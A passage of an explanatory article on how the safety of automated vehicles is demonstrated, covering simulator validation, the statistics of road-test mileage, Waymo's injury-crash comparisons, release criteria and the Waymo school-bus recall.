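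One way to check a simulator is to repeat its cases with a real vehicle. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this with a car running the Apollo driving system at a test track in California. They used simulation to find safe and unsafe cases involving a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, then repeated some of them on the track. There, 62.5% of the runs based on unsafe simulated cases were unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs based on safe ones were safe.

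This is encouraging for falsification, because most of the failures found in simulation pointed to real danger. It is less encouraging for estimating a rate. Suppose a simulator labels 1% of all cases unsafe and its errors are as common as in that experiment. The share that is unsafe in reality would be

$$0.01 \times 0.625 + 0.99 \times 0.067 \approx 0.073$$

or more than seven times the simulated figure. About nine in ten of the truly unsafe cases would be ones that the simulator had called safe. The experiment was small and its cases were not a random sample of driving, so these percentages do not apply to simulators in general. But when failures are rare, even a small share of wrongly "safe" cases can outweigh all the failures that the simulation finds.

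The Michigan team also ran track tests on a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. The car faced a dummy vehicle turning left across its path in five cases and a dummy child crossing the road in five others, and it passed all ten. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, ten passes would be compatible with a failure probability as high as 26%.

They also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles and saw several kinds of crash, as in the simulation. In one, the car had a green light and braked too late for a vehicle running a red light. These crashes suggest that the simulated ones did not come merely from a poor model of the car's brakes and steering. The test did not check perception, because the car again received the exact positions of the virtual vehicles. The team names simulated sensor data and realistic human behaviour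 as the two main gaps between simulation and reality.

The simulated traffic closely matched the human crash rate, but the team had tuned the drivers' mistakes to crash statistics, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new data would be. The match also concerns how people drive around other people, and people may behave differently around an automated car, for instance by stepping out in front of it because they expect it to stop.

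Under UN guidelines for validating automated driving, manufacturers should justify their simulations in five respects: what the simulation can represent, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the necessary training, and whether it suits its purpose. The EU regulation contains a similar credibility assessment. Suitability for the purpose matters because a simulator that reproduces braking distances to within a few centimetres may still produce camera images too clean to show how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

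To check a simulator for a particular estimate, an assessor should compare it with reality where errors would change the result most. For the braking car, the assessor would measure stopping distance and reaction time on a track with dummies about 10 to 17 m ahead, a range that covers both sides of the predicted edge. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues similarly suggest flying a representative selection of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the results with the simulation.

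Such comparisons can correct a wrong stopping distance, but directly confirming a failure probability of 4.3 in 10,000 would take thousands of staged step-outs. The rate itself therefore has to be checked by driving on real roads.

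## Demonstrating a safety level on the road

Driving in ordinary traffic avoids two weaknesses of simulation. Pedestrians step out at realistic rates and distances, and the car has to detect them with its own sensors. But serious failures are rare, and testers cannot make them more frequent on the road.

### How far a fleet has to drive

An annex to the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 contains a formula for the amount of driving. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, it assumes that harmful events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If that rate is exactly the highest acceptable one, *A*, the probability of no event in a distance or time *τ* is e^(−*Aτ*). The assessor sets this equal to *α*, the chance they are willing to take of passing a system that is only at the limit, and solves for *τ*:

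$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(\alpha)}{A}$$

For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05. With the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the formula gives 30 million hours of driving without a death. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million km. A thousand cars driving day and night would need nearly three and a half years to cover that distance.

The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level, and its example uses only about two-thirds. Demonstrating the same limit takes 10 or 11 million hours at that level and 46 million at 99%.

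The formula limits the chance that a bad fleet passes, but a good fleet may still fail. A fleet twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. An assessor can instead plan a test of 47 million hours that allows one death, which raises the chances of passing to 32% and 92%.

### Why a failed test cannot simply continue

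The assessor has to choose between these tests before the driving starts. Suppose they plan for 30 million hours, somebody dies, and they extend the test to 47 million hours, which allows one death. A fleet exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at 30 million hours and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so its total chance is 7.6% instead of 5%. A second extension, to 63 million hours with two deaths allowed, raises the total to 9.4%. If the assessor could keep extending the test forever, the fleet would be certain to pass eventually.

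Under the rule in ISO 21448, a test fails if a harmful event occurs before the test ends. The manufacturer then has to start a new test from zero, and may have to modify the system first, depending on how severe the event could have been.

Sequential tests, which statisticians developed in the 1940s, let the assessor check the results continuously and carry on after a failure. The assessor states two failure rates in advance and stops when the data clearly favour one of them. Betschinske and colleagues see not having to restart as the main advantage, ahead of a shorter minimum distance. They also found that an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems mistakenly compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one. That test needs less driving, but it does not keep an unacceptable system's chance of passing below *α*.

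### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

The best-known calculation of this kind dates from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to match or beat the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show an improvement, the distance is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

Here *λ*₀ is the human death rate and *λ* is the cars' true rate. *z_α* is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and *z_β* is 0.842 for an 80% chance that the test succeeds, or 0 for a 50% chance. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance.

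| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no deaths at all | 275 million |
| Show that it is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (even chance of success) | 5 billion |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| Show that it is lower, if it is truly 5% lower (80% chance of success) | 215 billion |

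A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for the first of these and nearly 10,000 years for the last. Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, then had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Riedmaier and colleagues cite a similar German estimate of 6.6 billion km for a system that drives only on motorways.

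Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's *Safety Impact*. That is 200 times the 2016 distance and almost exactly the first figure in the table. The company could reach this total because it released the cars in a few cities first, then collected most of the miles while carrying passengers.

The fleet has driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km), about half the EU figure of 900 million km. At 30 km/h, that is 14.6 million hours. Its reported total was 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the pace of early 2026, it would reach the EU figure in about another year and a half.

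Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. Nationally, about 1.8 vehicles are involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about 4.9 such involvements over the same distance. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet could have at most one. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of meeting that limit, while one ten times as safe would have a 91% chance.

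With so few events, the definition of an event also matters. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. A count of every fatal crash involving the fleet would include this one, even though another car hit him first.

### What Waymo's injury record shows

Injuries are common enough to compare with the human benchmark. Waymo publishes the reductions and shows their confidence intervals in charts. The crash counts below follow from its published figures. The intervals below come from a standard calculation for counts of this size, which treats the human benchmark as exact.

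| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The improvement varies widely between types of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 |
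| One vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| With a motorcycle | 8 | 43 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, where the reduction is only 48%. For head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, the figures are 9 for Waymo and 13 for human drivers, too small a difference to be statistically significant.

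### Disputes about the comparison

The benchmark includes all human drivers in the same counties, even drunk and distracted ones, and a comparison with safer drivers would narrow the gap. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, that compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison adjusts for newer cars, though not for better drivers. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

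Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the injury crashes, about 32%, that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. Changing the correction could therefore alter the size of Waymo's advantage but not reverse it. The figures for airbags and serious injuries do not include this correction, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

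The choice of roads matters more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark but 1.95 in its Phoenix benchmark. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark and 66% below the Phoenix benchmark. Waymo weights each city's benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. This is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes, but it makes the result depend on a model. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles, and does not adjust for the time of day. It also provides no evidence about safety in snow, which is rare in all these cities.

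Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash, so fewer people can be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody on board in 52% of the driverless car crashes reported to the American regulator. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with people on board, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the difference. Empty cars cannot explain the result for airbags, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

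The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% that reflects only the uncertainty from its small number of crashes.

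Judging which crashes people would report adds more uncertainty. If the researchers had classed twice as many of Waymo's crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 37%. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, a result that depends less on such judgements and is almost the same as Waymo's own. They also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This suggests that in most of the remaining rear-end collisions, the other driver ran into the Waymo.

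The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting by district may explain some of the gap. A single figure for San Francisco is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it comes from.

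### Operators that publish no mileage

American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but, according to IIHS, the other companies do not, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 for Zoox. These counts do not show which company was safer, because a larger fleet tends to have more crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the higher incident counts of Waymo and Cruise to their larger fleets.

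The same gap applies to Tesla, whose robotaxi service began after the period that IIHS studied. Miles that people drive with Tesla's driver-assistance software would be poor evidence about driverless operation, because an attentive person at the wheel prevents some of the crashes. The American data do not cover the robotaxis that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run in China. To compare those fleets with Waymo, an assessor would need records of their crashes and driverless miles, and a human benchmark for the same streets.

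Jang compared the kinds of crash that occur instead of how many, which made it possible to include every operator that reports in the United States. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the other car. But a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix of crashes. About four fifths of the driverless crashes involved Waymo cars, so the results describe Waymo much better than its competitors.

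The study also found several ways the federal data can mislead. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting only "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Towing is an unreliable sign of severity, because operators tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself even if the damage is slight. The operators also write the crash descriptions, which often omit relevant facts. Of 512 descriptions of crashes for which the report named a police agency, 237 did not mention the police and so gave no indication that the crash was one people would report.

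### Using milder events

Demonstrating a safety level takes far fewer miles for milder events than for deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The equivalent demonstration for deaths takes 275 million miles without a death.

Using injuries to judge the risk of death requires an assumption about how the two are related. A fleet with a fifth of the injuries would still kill as many people as human drivers do if each injury crash were five times as likely to be fatal. That could happen if the software prevented most minor crashes but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at full speed. But only about 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with 5.7% in the benchmark. This is encouraging, but Waymo's figure is based on three serious crashes, and part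 of the difference may come from some Waymo cars being empty and from the company's fuller reporting of minor injuries.

ISO 21448 makes the assumption explicit by dividing the accepted rate of harm by the probability that the dangerous behaviour leads to harm. Suppose step-outs are the only way the braking car can kill and 2% of its collisions are fatal. The accepted collision rate is then

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.02} = 5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

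and the test shrinks from 30 million hours to 600,000. With one step-out per 100 hours, the car has 4.3 collisions in a million hours, so it meets the limit. But it has only an 8% chance of driving 600,000 hours without a collision. If 4% of collisions were really fatal, the accepted collision rate should have been half as high, and a car that passed could be killing twice as many people as the limit allows.

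Near misses are even more frequent, and extreme value analysis uses them to estimate crash rates. It fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to the point of collision. Betschinske and colleagues report that this method needed much less driving than the standard test and gave crash rates consistent with traffic statistics, but that its estimates depended heavily on how the analyst measured closeness. For the braking car, a curve fitted to the many people who step out at 25 or 30 m would also have to hold for the very few who step out closer than 13.3 m.

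### Splitting a failure into parts

An assessor can also measure how often a dangerous situation arises separately from how often the car fails in it:

$$\text{collisions per hour} = \text{step-outs per hour} \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{step-out})$$

Suppose 10,000 hours of driving produce 100 step-outs. With 97.5% confidence, the true frequency is no more than about 1.22 per 100 hours. To stay within 5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, the car may hit a person in at most 4.1 of every 10,000 step-outs. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 9,000 step-outs without a collision. Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has at least 95% confidence.

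Waiting for 9,000 step-outs on the road would take 900,000 hours, longer than the undivided test. The method saves driving only if most of the step-outs come from a test track, a simulator or recordings of earlier vehicles. The assessor then has to show that these step-outs resemble those on the road.

Independent backups reduce the required testing much more. If a car misses a pedestrian only when both its camera and its laser scanner do, and it may miss at most one pedestrian in a million, each sensor may miss one in 1,000. Testing each sensor on 3,000 pedestrians then replaces a test on 3 million. As with duplicate flight computers, the calculation is wrong if the errors have a common cause, such as fog that blinds both sensors. To rule this out, the assessor needs to know the system's internal design. Most functions, such as the decision to brake, also have no fully independent second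 version.

### Starting from a cautious belief

Bayesian methods combine the driving record with what the assessor already believes, and this starting belief, called the prior, can greatly affect how many hours are needed. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible, demonstrating the 10⁻⁷ limit takes 30 million hours, as before. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that statisticians usually regard as neutral, it takes 19 million. Jeffreys' prior lowers the requirement without any extra evidence, because it gives more weight to rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior unless there is evidence for another.

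Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference, which lets the assessor count evidence from design and verification but guards against an overconfident prior. The assessor states only a limited belief, for example that the death rate is at or below a goal *ε* with probability *q*. The method then considers every starting opinion consistent with that belief and uses the least favourable one. In the simplest case, this puts all the good possibilities exactly at *ε* and all the bad ones just above the limit *A*, where they are hardest to detect. After *t* hours without a death, the confidence that the fleet meets the limit is at least

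$$\frac{q\,e^{-\varepsilon t}}{q\,e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-q)\,e^{-A t}}$$

The table uses a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and a goal ten times stricter.

| Initial belief that the fleet meets the goal | Hours without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 90% sure saves more than 20 million hours of driving, but has to justify the 90%. One who starts at 95% needs no driving, so the result is only as reliable as the initial belief. A death during the driving makes the safety level harder to demonstrate, because the stated belief allows a rate of zero and the death rules that out. The least favourable opinion consistent with the belief then leaves no confidence at all, unless the assessor can also justify a lowest plausible rate.

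Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road driving required, including most of those above. They rated each by whether its effect can be calculated, what could make it invalid, what is still missing and how much the assessor must know about the system's internals. None was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none could replace road driving entirely. The review covers combining methods only briefly, but this seems the most practical way to use them, since an error in one method's assumptions is easier to notice when another method gives a different answer.

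### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an online discussion in December 2025, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for an assessor whose only evidence is driving, but points out that it assumes neither the car nor its use changes. Developers update automated cars often. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a Waymo recall over closed construction zones, and the remedy for a recall is usually another change.

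Even if an update lengthened the braking car's reaction time by only 0.1 s, from 0.5 to 0.6 s, the car would need 14.3 m to stop and would hit 6.7 pedestrians in 10,000 step-outs instead of 4.3. The millions of hours driven before the update would reflect only the old rate.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. The pooled figure indicates whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Suppose the latest version has driven 20 million miles and is twice as likely as its predecessors to cause a serious injury. Waymo's cars have had one such crash per 90 million miles. At twice that rate, the new version would have a 64% chance of having had none yet. A doubling of all injury crashes, from about 13 to 27, would be much easier to notice,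 so there is good reason to monitor milder events after every update.

The previous version's driving record can still support a claim about the new version. If an assessor is 95% confident that the previous version met the limit and 95% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 90% confident in the new one before it has driven on the road. Developers support the second claim by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. This works best when only the software has changed, since a new or repositioned camera would have recorded different images. Recorded traffic also cannot react, so if the new software brakes harder than the old, the recording does not show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

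## Deciding on release when failures are known

When deciding on release, the assessor usually has a list of scenarios in which the system fails and an estimate of how often it will fail in use. Each can expose an error in the other. Suppose the estimate for the braking car is 4.3 collisions in 10,000 step-outs, and a search then finds the lamp-post fault, which causes a collision in about 2.8% of step-outs. That fault alone causes about 65 times as many collisions as the estimate gives for all failures together, so the estimate is wrong, and the assessor has to repeat it with runs that reach the stretch behind the lamp post. If random runs produce a kind of failure that is not on the list, the search missed it and has probably missed others.

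### Six questions about each failure

Once the list and the rate agree, the assessor can go through the failures one kind at a time.

1. Is it realistic? If not, the tester corrects the simulation and searches again, because impossible failures may have crowded out real ones.
2. Is it inside the operational design domain? If not, the assessor checks that the system notices when it leaves the domain and can stop safely. A robotaxi that works only in dry weather will sometimes get caught in a shower.
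3. Could a competent driver or pilot have avoided it? For ACAS X, a near collision caused by another pilot's last-second turn might count as unavoidable.
4. How often would it occur? This is the exposure of the scenario multiplied by the chance of failure in it.
5. How severe is it? The assessor needs both the typical outcome and the worst credible one.
6. Does it reveal a wider fault? Engineers trace the cause and look for other situations where it would do damage.

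Here are the answers for the braking car, with an impossible failure added:

| Failure | Avoidable? | In 10,000 step-outs | Impact speed | Wider fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-out at 10.8–13.3 m | Yes, under the EU formula | 3.0 | Up to 5.5 m/s | Slow reaction, which affects every hazard | Repair |
| Step-out nearer than 10.8 m | Not at 10 m/s, but mostly at 5 m/s | 1.3 | 5.5–10 m/s | Possibly the choice of speed | Count in the total, review the speed |
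| Step-out behind the lamp post | Yes | 284 | 10 m/s | Perhaps anything that hides a person | Block release |
| Pedestrian appears from nowhere | – | – | – | In the simulator only | Correct the simulator |

### Failures that block release

Some failures should block release however low the average failure rate is. The clearest case is a failure that could kill or seriously injure someone, happens inside the operational design domain, and would not happen to a competent driver. Aviation similarly allows no single failure to be catastrophic, even if it is extremely rare. The EU's scenario requirements also apply to a vehicle regardless of its overall risk.

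A severe failure with an unknown cause should also block release, even if it has occurred only once. Until engineers find the cause, they can't estimate how often the failure will recur or where else it might appear. The same applies to a failure that casts doubt on the estimated failure rate, such as two sensors missing the same pedestrian when the estimate assumed they fail independently. Mild or unavoidable failures can count toward the total instead of blocking release.

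Developers can sometimes release a system before repairing it if they restrict its use. In another Waymo recall, the company tightened the weather limits on its service while still developing the full remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

After a repair, the assessor also has to estimate the rate again, because the repair may not work everywhere and may cause new failures.

Blocking release over every avoidable failure would go too far, because a good human driver will always do better than the machine in some variation of some scenario. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, therefore require Waymo's software to match a model driver overall in each group of similar scenarios, but not in every scenario. This seems reasonable for small differences, provided that somebody still examines each severe failure in a group that passes.

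### Which driver could have avoided it?

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two computer models of a competent driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) presents such models as a response to the difficulty of proving that a system meets a target rate in every operational design domain.

The driver in the regulation's first model takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking. The car then takes 0.6 s to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 m/s². The driver in the second model can anticipate a collision and brake gently beforehand. Regulators wrote both models for three motorway situations: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle, or a vehicle ahead slows down. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared recorded events with simplified versions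 and found that the choice of parameters affects how the model drivers perform.

Waymo's model driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is never drunk, tired or distracted, and it responds faster the more suddenly a danger becomes clear. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The simulation also runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome as the model's result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it took the role of the driver who had to respond. Waymo reported a 93% reduction for its own software.

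Applying different reference drivers to the pedestrian who steps out 12 m ahead gives different verdicts on the braking car:

| Driver | Distance needed to stop | Avoids the pedestrian at 12 m? | Collisions in 10,000 step-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU formula, at 10 m/s | 10.8 m | Yes | 1.3 |
| Careful driver who slowed to 7 m/s | 11.1 m | Yes | 1.5 |
| The braking car | 13.3 m | No | 4.3 |
| Driver at 10 m/s who reacts in 1 s | 18.3 m | No | 34 |
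| First model in Regulation 157, at 10 m/s | 21.0 m | No | 87 |

The last row applies a motorway driver model outside its intended setting, to a city street, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. Measured against that driver, the car has no avoidable failures from step-outs apart from the lamp-post fault.

Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child in Santa Monica and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). This comparison assumes that both drivers approached at 17 mph. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as braking from 15.9 mph to a stop, because 17² − 6² is about 15.9². If the car had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard, it would have stopped in time. By the same arithmetic,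 the attentive human would have stopped in time from 9 mph.

The main question is whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the child had got out of the fifth car in a queue and crossed between it and the car in front, which is unsurprising outside a school. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave in school zones at drop-off times, so investigators can consider the approach speed as well as the braking.

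To pass Waymo's own test, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group. A collision with a child counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian. Waymo also gives NIEON a faster response in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes it harder to match.

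The test does not produce a crash rate, because its scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. It also covers only conflicts that somebody else starts by doing something surprising. A school bus stopping to let children off is not surprising, so a car could pass the whole test and still drive past a stopped school bus. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise scenario testing in general for concentrating on collisions and neglecting other aspects of good driving.

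### Both kinds of evidence in one safety case

A safety case can include both a claim about the overall rate and a claim that no unacceptable failure remains. It needs both, as the braking car example shows. Suppose the maker allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from step-outs and also promises that the car will avoid every collision the EU formula requires a vehicle to avoid. The maker can slow the car from 36 to 30 km/h, halve its reaction time, or do both.

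| Change | Deaths per hour from step-outs | Rate claim | Avoidability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | Fails | Fails |
| Slower speed | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | Holds | Fails |
| Faster reaction | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | Fails | Holds |
| Both | 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ | Holds | Holds |

The slower car still hits people who step out between 7.9 and 9.9 m ahead, whom a faster-reacting car would miss. The faster-reacting car avoids every collision the formula requires it to avoid, but at 36 km/h the unavoidable collisions alone exceed its allowance. An assessor who checked only one of these two requirements would approve a car that fails the other.

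Several documents describe what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists topics that the safety case has to address but sets no failure rate. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the case's assumptions still hold. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring after release. However, the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, exempts systems that were in operation or under development when the document came out, which would include the robotaxi fleets already on the road.

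The guidance for the two UN regulations, dated November 13, 2026, covers the structure of the safety case, the credibility of tests, and in-service monitoring. A draft from May, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also discusses confirmatory tests, which let authorities check a manufacturer's claims themselves. The guidance adds no new obligations, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

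Waymo's published approach combines collision-avoidance tests with hazard analysis, hardware checks and simulated deployments, in which new software drives through recorded traffic. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that monitoring after release shows whether the cars meet the metrics the company used to approve them.

This leaves a company largely judging its own evidence unless someone else reviews it. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations", and asked for independent assessment. The reviewer has to check how the cars behave as well as the paperwork. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) judges a claim partly by whether the developer has formally specified the process behind it, but a company's cars can still drive past school buses even if its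 process for handling them is well specified.

### Waymo and the school buses

A software update introduced the fault that led to Waymo's recall. According to NHTSA's recall report, the cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22.

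On October 17, NHTSA opened an investigation because of a media report that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on September 22. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On October 30, Waymo decided on a fix, which it installed between November 5 and 17.

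On November 20, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student was still in the road. According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), five of the incidents happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the correction yet, since the rollout took until November 17.

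The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On December 2, the company's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

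In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total. Five violations in roughly five weeks of school is a lower rate than the earlier 1.5 a week, but even at the old rate, there was about a one in four chance of five or fewer. The Austin figures therefore did not yet show that the correction had worked.

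The incidents also had more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 incidents were not linked to it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes an incident on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody on board stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Although this was the same kind of failure on the road, correcting the software's prediction of other vehicles would not have prevented it, so a different part of the system has to change.

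In November 2026, NHTSA opened its query into the recall remedy, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, a period that includes about 20 weeks of school. This is better evidence of improvement than the January figures. By the rule of three, it would put Austin's rate at no more than about 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the original rate, if the cars still met as many buses and the cameras still recorded every violation. But changes made after the recall may have caused the improvement, and NHTSA still has to determine whether the remedy itself was adequate.

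### Disqualifying, or part of the total?

The Austin district treated the failure as disqualifying, at least while children were travelling. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children crossing the road rely on that rule. Koopman and Widen's argument that a good record does not excuse careless driving supports the district's position. Consumer Reports similarly argues that, in regulation generally, findings of "overall safety" should not replace compliance with enforceable standards.

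FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports an Austin police official's point that about 98% of drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo's fleet with individual drivers is a little unfair, because its cars all run the same software and together meet far more buses than any person does. But the comparison does highlight the most worrying problem, that the violations continued after the company had announced a correction.

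Waymo pointed to its overall record, which at the time showed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and a twelvefold reduction in those involving pedestrians. It also said that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision and that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Waymo's safety chief said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country.

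Nobody outside Waymo can check the claim about human drivers. The district has issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo's 24 citations are about one in 290 of the total. Its cars therefore did better than average only if they accounted for more than one in 290 encounters with stopped buses in Austin, and Waymo's national figure does not include that share. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence, because 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 12% per pass.

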